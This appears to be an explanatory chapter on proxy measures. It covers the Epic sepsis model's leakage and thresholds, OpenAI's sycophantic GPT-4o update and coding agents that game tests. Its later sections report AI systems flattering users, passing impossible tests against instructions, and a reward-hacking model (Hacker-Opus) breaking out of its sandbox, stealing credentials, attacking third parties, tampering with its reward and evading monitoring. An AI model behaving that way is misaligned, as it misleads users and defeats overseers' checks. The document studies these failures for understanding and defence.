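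The point about thresholds is true but does not answer the main criticism. AUROC takes account of every possible threshold, so no choice of threshold could have improved the 0.63. A higher threshold would also have missed more cases than the 67% the model already missed. TechTarget describes another study in which the model was more specific at thresholds of 8 to 10 but missed more cases, and clinicians had acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the threshold. The 183 patients are a real potential benefit, but to find them staff would have had to assess 6,971 flagged patients, or 38 for each one.

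### Predictions made after the doctor has acted

Kamran and colleagues measured how much the first version depended on doctors' decisions. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. For these, they recorded when staff first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test for suspected sepsis). In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers then scored the model three times, leaving out more of the late predictions each time.

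| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order that suggests treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, flagged patients were about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient in the hospital. The strong result in the first row includes scores from after the patient had met the criteria, when a prediction is no longer useful.

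The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 has two possible causes. Without the orders, the model loses its leaked information, but it also has less data of every other kind because the patient has spent less time in hospital. To separate the two, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used only vital signs, nursing assessments, demographic details and past visits. On the same comparison, its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. If the shortage of data lowered both scores equally, the remaining 0.06 came from inputs that reflect doctors' decisions. This split is rough, but a second check supports it. They grouped the sepsis cases by the number of orders on record when treatment began, and in every group Epic's model did worse before treatment than before patients met the formal criteria.

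Removing antibiotic orders alone would probably not have stopped the leak. The AUROC was 0.55 when the researchers cut the record at the first antibiotic or fluid order, and 0.49 when they cut it at the first blood culture or lactate test. Doctors tend to order these tests before antibiotics or fluids, so part of the difference comes from the earlier cut. But a test order also signals that a doctor suspects sepsis, and a model can use that signal as easily as a prescription.

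The alerts often came too late at other hospitals as well. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston, where the model's first version was in live use. Among visits with both an alert and sepsis, half the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero.

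Late alerts could still help if they prompt a doctor who suspects sepsis to act. When Becker's Hospital Review asked Epic about the Michigan results, a spokesperson pointed to studies that had found benefits for patients. Dutta and colleagues discuss one, in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after the alerts began. They warn that this study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that greater awareness may have led staff to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone. Kamran and colleagues cite another study, which found that patients did not receive antibiotics any sooner. The evidence on outcomes is therefore mixed, and a poor AUROC before treatment is not enough to establish whether the alerts help patients.

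### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. Company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* show that Epic addressed each of the main criticisms. It advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before use, adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders. The new version is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones.

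Its label follows Sepsis-3, an international definition that researchers can compute from health records. A patient counts as having sepsis if doctors order a body-fluid culture and give antibiotics, and a standard score of organ dysfunction rises by at least two points at about the same time.

The largest independent test so far is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). It covered 227,091 hospital and emergency department encounters at four health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own past patients. To compare the sites, the researchers used the threshold at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

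| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Encounters without sepsis correctly left unflagged | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Flagged encounters that had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version was clearly better than the first, which ran in the background on the same patients. The first version had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the encounters it flagged at 60% sensitivity had sepsis. Yet by Epic's count in August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations, representing 731 hospitals, used the new one.

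The comparison doesn't show which of Epic's changes helped most. The second version had a new design, a new label and local tuning, and Wong and colleagues scored both versions against Sepsis-3, which only the second had been trained on. They note that their results can't be used to judge the model without tuning. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the untuned model at three hospitals near Boston, where it reached an AUROC of 0.86, within the range of the four tuned sites. Tuning may therefore account for little of the improvement, although the two studies used different patients and scoring methods.

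### Why most alarms are false

Even a fairly accurate model produces mostly false alarms when the condition is rare. If p is the share of encounters with sepsis, the share of flagged encounters that have it is

(sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model flags, and specificity the share of other encounters that it clears. Applied to 10,000 encounters at Michigan, the figures in the table above give:

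| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 246 | 164 | 410 |
| No sepsis | 1,630 | 7,960 | 9,590 |
| Total | 1,876 | 8,124 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,876 flagged encounters, 246 (13%) had sepsis. The model wrongly flagged only 17% of the encounters without sepsis, but these were 23 times as common as encounters with sepsis, so staff would face between six and seven false alarms for every real one.

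The rarity of sepsis also explains why MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower share of correct alarms than Oregon. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, and sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, about half of MetroHealth's flagged encounters would have been real cases instead of a fifth.

The 60% sensitivity is an overstatement because it excludes some sepsis cases. The second version gives unreliable scores in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and left out patients who met the sepsis criteria during that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught 54% of all sepsis cases at Emory and 42% at Michigan.

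### Label, inputs, hospital and time window

Published AUROCs for the two versions range from 0.47 to 0.94. Much of this variation comes from differences in how and where researchers tested the model.

The definition of sepsis can considerably change how accurate a model appears. Dutta and colleagues trained the second version on local data at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, and ran it on 198,494 encounters in 2024 without showing the scores to staff. The same scores had an AUROC of 0.94 under the definition that Medicare uses to judge hospitals, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition, so the choice of label alone made a difference of 0.09. These figures show only the effect of the label used in testing. Measuring how much training on billing codes harmed the first version would require retraining it on a better label with the same inputs, which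 none of these studies did.

Sepsis-3 is also an imperfect label for training. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose to start 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. A model that predicts this onset exactly could still warn clinicians hours late.

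Leaked inputs seem to matter less in the second version. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found no fall for Sepsis-3 when they cut the record at the first culture or antibiotic order, but this is weak evidence because their study defined the onset of Sepsis-3 as the time of the first culture or antibiotic. Their result for the Medicare definition is more informative because its onset depends on vital signs and organ function, and there the AUROC fell only slightly. However, when they cut the record at the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 dropped from 0.89 to 0.75. This cut may also have changed which patients the analysis included, because another measure of accuracy, which usually rises when a condition is more common, improved at the same time.

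Even with the same model, label and method, the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across hospitals. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, by Malcom, describes an earlier study of that version at nine hospitals, which found worse results where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. One reason for the differences is that a model can easily rank a sprained ankle below a serious infection, so a hospital with many minor cases gets a higher AUROC. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 there was 0.89 over all encounters but only 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. The same effect probably contributed to the high scores at Emory and MetroHealth, where half of all encounters lasted about five hours or less.

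The signs of sepsis also vary within a single hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that 95% of the clinical variables it examined had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 38% in intensive care. Statistical significance depends on the number of patients as well as the strength of the association, so these percentages may exaggerate the difference. But in certain departments, some routine measurements, such as the white blood cell count, did not distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it.

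Whether an alarm counts as correct depends on the time window. In Houston, 31% of the alerts were correct if sepsis at any point in the hospital stay counted, including before the alert, but only 8% if it had to follow within six hours. Tuttle and colleagues found a similar contrast for the second version. They first judged each patient once, by the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis or, for patients without sepsis, in the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, with six false alarms for each correct one. When they judged the scores hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alarms for each correct one.

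The second method is closer to a nurse's experience, because nurses must respond to each alert without knowing whether or when sepsis will occur. But its result of 0.62 is unusually low. Wong and colleagues also evaluated individual predictions, using a 12-hour window, and found AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.85. The difference may come from the lack of local tuning at the Boston hospitals or from details of the method, such as averaging the results over each hour of the stay.

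### Testing a score before staff see it

A hospital can run a sepsis model silently for several months, as Mass General Brigham did, and compare its scores with what happens to the patients. Running it silently keeps alerts from changing the labels. If a live alert leads a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, a patient who would otherwise have counted as a false alarm may meet the Sepsis-3 criteria. Wong and colleagues tested the second version while its alerts were live, which could have inflated their results. They think a large effect is unlikely, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not rise and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version.

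The hospital should use the silent run to choose its own threshold, counting only scores from before the first treatment or test order. Emory needed a threshold of 37 to catch 60% of cases. That threshold would have caught a smaller share at Michigan, where the model already missed 40% at a threshold of 14. Retraining the model or changing how staff order tests could shift the right threshold again.

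The test should also include the rules for showing alerts, because they can change how well the scores perform. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, for example for eight hours after the first, to reduce the burden on staff. Tuttle and colleagues simulated this rule and found that the hourly AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms had silenced later, correct alerts.

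Even a careful silent test would leave some missed cases undetected. Sepsis-3 requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated counts as not having sepsis, and a correct warning about that patient counts as a false alarm. To find such cases, doctors would have to review a sample of patient records, including those of some patients whom neither the model nor the staff had flagged.

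## The GPT-4o update trained on user approval

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that flattered users and encouraged their bad ideas, then withdrew it within days. Part of the training had rewarded responses that users approved of. Approval is a proxy for the quality of an answer, like the medical bills used in the hospital risk score. Users usually approve of good answers, but they also approve of answers that agree with them. Before the release, OpenAI relied on a test that also measured approval, so the update looked like an improvement.

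### Adding up reward signals

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tunes its chatbot models. OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large body of text, trains it further on examples of ideal responses, and then applies reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them using several reward signals and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

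The simplest way to combine the signals is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + …

Each r is the rating from one signal, and each w is that signal's weight. OpenAI has not published its formula or weights, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose a user plans to quit a steady job tomorrow to start a business that has no customers. A frank answer explains the risks, and a flattering one praises the user's courage. The primary signal rates the quality of the advice, and the approval signal predicts whether the user will click thumbs-up.

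| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Approval signal | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Reward with no weight on approval | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Reward with 25% of the weight on approval | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Reward with 50% of the weight on approval | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The flattering answer scores higher than the frank one when approval has more than 37.5% of the weight, although neither answer has changed. If two changes each move 25% of the weight to a signal that favours flattery, the frank answer still scores higher when engineers test either change alone, but the flattering answer scores higher when they combine them. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and it reports that each change in the April update had looked beneficial on its own.

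Even a small lead in reward can have a large effect on behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse training that maximises reward while penalising departures from the original model. In the ideal case, the probability of each answer after training is proportional to

original probability × e^(β × reward)

where β sets how strongly training favours reward. Suppose the frank and flattering answers are equally likely at first and the flattering one leads by 0.1. Its probability rises to 73% if β is 10 and to 95% if β is 30.

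### The release and the rollback

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when it is false or unwise.

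OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

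OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering users excessively, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It named mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as safety concerns, but did not estimate how many people the update had affected. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, highlighted a Reddit user's report that ChatGPT had called an absurd business idea genius and recommended putting $30,000 into it.

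OpenAI's early assessment was that user feedback, which can favour agreeable responses, had probably amplified the shift, and that the other changes may have contributed. ChatGPT's memory of a user had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a general effect. A wrong cost function is therefore the likely diagnosis, but the public evidence for it is weaker than in the hurricane experiment. OpenAI has not published a comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs signal.

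### How the update passed review

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it. The offline evaluations used fixed sets of prompts to test abilities such as mathematics and coding, as well as the model's conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

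The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users who might try to cause harm with the model. OpenAI also tested responses on high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. Neither kind of test was likely to catch a model that encouraged ordinary users to act rashly on everyday problems.

Staff experienced in designing the model's behaviour also spent time talking to it. Some said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about a change in tone and style. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

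Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which compares the responses of users given the new version with those of users who still have the old one. The company looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI weighed this against a few testers' impressions and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

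In OpenAI's account, the testers noticed something wrong but did not identify it. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports instead that the team responsible for the model's tone had found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. The version had won the A/B tests because users returned more often. If this report is right, the human review identified the fault, and the company overrode the warning because of the A/B results.

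### Why the A/B test could not expose the fault

The A/B test measured approval reasonably well. Because it used new conversations, it could have exposed a model that pleased users only on prompts like those in its training data. But it could not distinguish approval of good advice from approval of flattery. In the invented example, a model would score higher on approval the more often it flattered, from 0.4 if it always gave the frank answer to 0.9 if it always gave the flattering one.

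Adding participants to the A/B test would only have made the measurement of approval more precise. A longer test might have helped if people tire of flattery, and OpenAI did conclude that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A more direct remedy would have been to keep the A/B test but have someone other than the user judge the responses.

Testers can ask a factual question twice, once neutrally and once with a remark such as "I think the answer is X", where X is wrong. A model that answers only the neutral version correctly is sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues used a set of such questions published in 2024, so such tests existed before the April update.

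Personal advice is harder to test because it often has no agreed right answer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases, on average. On more general requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time, and the models did so 47 percentage points more often, on average.

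### How flattery affects people, and whether they prefer it

Cheng and colleagues also ran two experiments on the effects of such answers. In one, 804 people read about a conflict and saw either a sycophantic AI response or one that agreed with the human consensus. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

| Effect of the sycophantic version | Invented conflict | Participant's own conflict |
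|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the response | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained or tested on their ratings would therefore have favoured the version that left them less willing to apologise. However, the experiments measured participants' intentions after a single exchange, not their later behaviour. Lee (2026) reports in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* that the study appeared in *Science* in March 2026 and that its experiments had 2,405 participants.

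Shapira and colleagues examined public reward models, which learn from human comparisons to predict which response people will prefer. For each question, they had a language model write 64 responses that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave agreement the higher average score on only about 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several new responses to each question and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. Even so, a model tuned by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic over the whole set of questions than it had been before tuning.

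Shapira and colleagues also cite studies in which people trusted systems less when those systems rarely challenged them. The April update is evidence of this. Users in the A/B test seemed to like it, yet its general release caused a backlash within days. People may enjoy a single flattering answer but not a constant stream of them. The wider audience may also have differed from the test users.

Sycophancy may also depend on who gives the ratings. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes John Schulman, a prominent reinforcement learning researcher, who suggests that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the response. Shapira and colleagues make a similar conjecture. Someone with a mistaken belief may ask a question based on it and then prefer the response that confirms it, whereas an independent rater is less likely to share the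 mistake. If so, thumbs ratings in ChatGPT would be especially vulnerable, because they come from the person who asked the question. This remains a conjecture because Shapira and colleagues did not compare the two ways of collecting ratings.

### Reward over-optimisation

Training a model too hard on an imperfect reward signal can make it worse while its measured reward continues to rise. This is called *reward over-optimisation*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in an artificial setting in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its judgments of pairs of responses. They then optimised a language model for the score from one of the small models, the proxy, and used the large model's score as the measure of true quality.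 The large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score continued to rise.

One method they used is called best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks its favourite. The gain in true quality followed the formula

gain = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. The distance d measures how far the selection has shifted the mix of responses from the original model's. (It is the square root of a standard measure called the KL divergence.) It is about 1.2 when the proxy picks from 10 responses and 2.4 when it picks from 1,000. The gain is largest at d = a/2b and is gone by d = a/b, after which the selected responses are worse than the original model's. The formula, fitted with n up to 1,000, also predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

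Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem. But penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point, a common precaution, worked no better in this experiment than stopping training earlier.

Recent work puts a limit on how much more data can help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove for a simplified model of training that

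gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL divergence that training allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in the true quality of responses, and p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit and risks over-optimisation. The logarithm grows so slowly that, if p is 1, increasing the data from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about a fifth. In experiments that used up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human raters, a formula of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

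These results may explain only part of what went wrong with GPT-4o. In both studies, the labels came from the model that defined true quality, so the proxy was wrong only where it had learned those labels imperfectly, and more data could reduce those errors. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, however, may themselves favour flattery, in which case more ratings would only help a reward model predict that preference more accurately.

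Lambert thinks OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the thumbs ratings and that this model was probably too easy to over-optimise. He attributes the episode partly to ordinary over-optimisation and partly to training on user data without enough controls. He rejects the suspicion, common among people he knows in the field, that OpenAI made the model sycophantic on purpose. The published evidence does not show how much each cause contributed.

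### What changed, and how sycophantic later models are

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems in a model as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its review, give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even small changes. In its first explanation, it had promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight in training. Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw no easy fix and considered sycophancy a problem for the whole industry.

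OpenAI changed the reward for its next major model, GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that changes to training have more effect than changes to a system prompt, so the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. In the invented example with equal weights, subtracting more than 0.1 from the flattering answer's reward would give the frank answer the higher reward again. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty of this kind as the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. They warn that a model may learn to exploit errors in the system that detects agreement.

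On OpenAI's offline sycophancy test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic responses 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. These A/B tests were informative because they measured sycophancy in the responses instead of users' approval of them. However, OpenAI does not say whether the tests' scoring system was independent of the one used in training. If it was not, the tests could have missed the same kinds of flattery as the training signal.

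Surge AI, a company that evaluates AI models, describes a backlash in August 2025 from users who found GPT-5 stiff and robotic after GPT-4o. OpenAI then made GPT-5 warmer. In an announcement quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, OpenAI said that internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

Measurements from another company show that sycophancy has become less common but has not disappeared. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what to do in their personal lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not.

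Anthropic then trained new models on artificial relationship conversations that imitated this pressure. It tested them by having them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new data, because other parts of the training also changed. The grader was also a Claude model, although staff checked a small sample of its decisions.

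Reducing sycophancy can also go too far. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. A model that disagreed with everyone would get a perfect score on a test in which the user is always wrong, so a sycophancy test also needs cases in which the user is right.

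## Coding agents rewarded for passing tests

Models that write software can be trained with automatic tests, which run a program and check its output. Unlike the reward for the April 2025 update, which depended partly on what users liked, test results don't depend on users' opinions. They are still a proxy, because tests check a program on a few inputs and its users need it to work on all of them. A coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands by itself, can make the tests pass without doing the job. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, or gaming the tests.

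### How gamed code earns full reward

In this kind of training, the developer gives the model a programming task and a set of tests. Each test runs the model's program on one input and compares the output with the expected answer. In the simplest version, an attempt earns a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

Suppose the task is to write a program that takes a car's speed, v, and returns its braking distance, v²/14, and the tests check three speeds. Program A calculates the distance from the formula. Program B stores the expected answers for the three tested speeds and returns zero for any other speed.

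| Speed (m/s) | Tested? | Correct distance (m) | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Yes | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 14 | Yes | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 28 | Yes | 56.0 | 56.0 | 56.0 |
| 21 | No | 31.5 | 31.5 | 0 |

Both programs earn the full reward, although program B is useless at 21 m/s. Program B is overfitted to its tests, like the braking cubic, which matched every measurement and failed at the next speed. But the model that wrote program B need not be overfitted to its training tasks. Given a new task with visible tests, it could write another such list and earn full reward again. It would therefore score very well on a held-out test that used the same reward, and more training tasks of the same kind would only reinforce the habit. Correcting this failure requires changing what earns the reward.

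Gamed attempts make up the largest share of rewarded attempts on tasks that the model can't yet solve. If 800 of 1,000 attempts at an easy task solve it properly and 10 game the tests, about 1% of the rewarded attempts are gamed. On a hard task, perhaps 2 attempts solve it and 10 game the tests, which raises the share to 83%. If a mistake in the tests makes every correct program fail, training rewards only gaming.

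### Tasks that no correct program can pass

Gaming is hard to count in ordinary work because a program that passes its tests may be correct. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed this ambiguity by making the tests contradict the written task. In the braking example, a test might require 15 m at 14 m/s. Any program that passes such a test violates the task, so the pass rate is the gaming rate and the ideal score is zero.

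The researchers altered 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix real problems in open-source software, and 103 short algorithm problems from LiveCodeBench. Each task had two impossible versions. One changed a single expected answer, and the other added a test that contradicted an existing one. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any altered task whose tests still passed with the original correct fix or with no change to the code. In the main runs, they told agents to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong.

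Anthropic uses its own impossible tasks. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports how often that model and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 gamed the check. Each rate in the table is the share of impossible tasks on which the model did so.

| Model | Impossible task | Weak or no instruction against gaming | Strong instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
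| GPT-5 | SWE-bench, one answer changed | – | 76% |
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench, contradictory tests | 66% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | SWE-bench, contradictory tests | 55% | 50% |
| o3 | SWE-bench, contradictory tests | – | 49% |
| GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench, one answer changed | – | 2.9% |
| GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench, contradictory tests | 92% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's coding problems | 45.0% | 37.5% |
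| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's coding problems | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's computer-use tasks | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's computer-use tasks | 13.3% | 3.8% |

These rates apply only when the tests contradict the task, which is presumably uncommon in a well-kept project, so GPT-5's rate of three-quarters does not describe its everyday work. Some passes may also be misunderstandings. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 justified code that contradicted the task as a way to stay compatible with older software, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had misread the requirement. Still, on the larger software projects the agents often carried on despite clear instructions to stop when the tests were wrong.

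Instructions had a very large effect on the short problems and a much smaller one on the larger projects. For Opus 4.6, the instruction against gaming even coincided with a higher rate of gaming on computer-use tasks, in which the model operates a graphical interface. A developer therefore can't assume a warning that works in one setting will work in another.

More capable models generally gamed the tests more often in 2025, although the newer Claude models did so less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Models also gamed the tests more often on impossible versions of tasks that were originally easy. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a hard task takes longer to understand even if the agent is only looking for a shortcut.

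Anthropic's figures show an improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, but they can't be compared directly with those for GPT-5 because the tasks and tools differ. Both companies have since released newer models, and there are signs that the underlying tendency persists. In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wrote that several frontier models had reasoned explicitly during training about what the grader would reward, without any special prompt. Their evidence included the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 and two evaluations of GPT-5.6. A model can reason this way and still do the task properly, but such reasoning makes good behaviour under test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

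### Whether gaming spreads to other behaviour

Writing bad code to pass tests does limited harm if the habit stays within programming exercises. Anthropic studied whether it does in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, August 2026). The researchers used large-scale reinforcement learning to train a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 environments they knew could be gamed. Each environment, meaning a task together with its tools and grader, came from Anthropic's real training. The researchers considered the result a plausible picture of what might happen if a developer made no serious effort to prevent gaming.

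The model, called Hacker-Opus, learned to game the tasks and then behaved far worse in simulations. In simulated security exercises, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to obtain an answer key. In one exercise, it attacked a third party's infrastructure even after describing it as real. It also tampered with its own reward, tried to evade safety monitoring, and gave dangerous biological advice to satisfy a grader.

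Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack in the same simulations, which is good evidence that the added training caused the change. The evidence is weaker on which part of the training was responsible, because Hacker-Opus also received a great deal of extra reinforcement learning. Training a second copy for just as long on repaired versions of the 80 environments would separate the effect of gaming from the effect of the extra training.

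Hacker-Opus appeared well behaved in tests that had no obvious grader, or no harmful action that would earn a high reward. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the task at hand. When it did act harmfully, its written reasoning focused strongly on satisfying the grader or getting a high score. The simplest interpretation is that the model had learned to pursue reward by any available means, and that this led to serious harm only when harmful actions would earn a high reward.

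This makes the fault hard to find. The researchers note that ordinary alignment tests, which look for bad behaviour in a wide range of situations, gave little sign of a problem. The faults in the sepsis score and the hurricane model were similarly hard to find, because they appeared only when testers created the right conditions.

The researchers deliberately created the conditions for gaming, so the experiment cannot show how often ordinary training produces such a model. Developers also try to find and repair vulnerable environments. The harmful actions took place in simulations, but these imitated real incidents from 2026 in which AI agents had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. The researchers tentatively conclude that gaming in training is a plausible risk factor behind those incidents.

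Anthropic has acknowledged that its pre-release checks failed to warn of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. It has since added a hacking exercise that is impossible to solve within the permitted limits. It is also repairing or removing training environments that reward misbehaviour, though it says this becomes harder as models advance.

### Describing the behaviour differently in training

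Developers can also keep the flawed reward and change the instructions that accompany it. In *inoculation prompting*, they ask for the unwanted behaviour during training and drop the request afterwards. If they ask for a program that works only on the visible test, a model that writes one is following instructions, so it is less likely to learn to write such programs when nobody asks for them.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this on a small model, Qwen 2 7B. They trained it on solutions to simple programming problems, and every solution had the expected answer written into its code. They then gave the model new problems without the special instruction and ran each of its solutions on the visible test and two hidden ones. They counted a solution as gamed if it passed the visible test but failed the hidden ones.

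Training with the instruction produced more correct solutions and less gaming than training without it. With two of the four instructions tested, the model was better than before training, even though every training example contained a gamed solution, probably because it still learned correct syntax and how to follow requests. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the benefit did not come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

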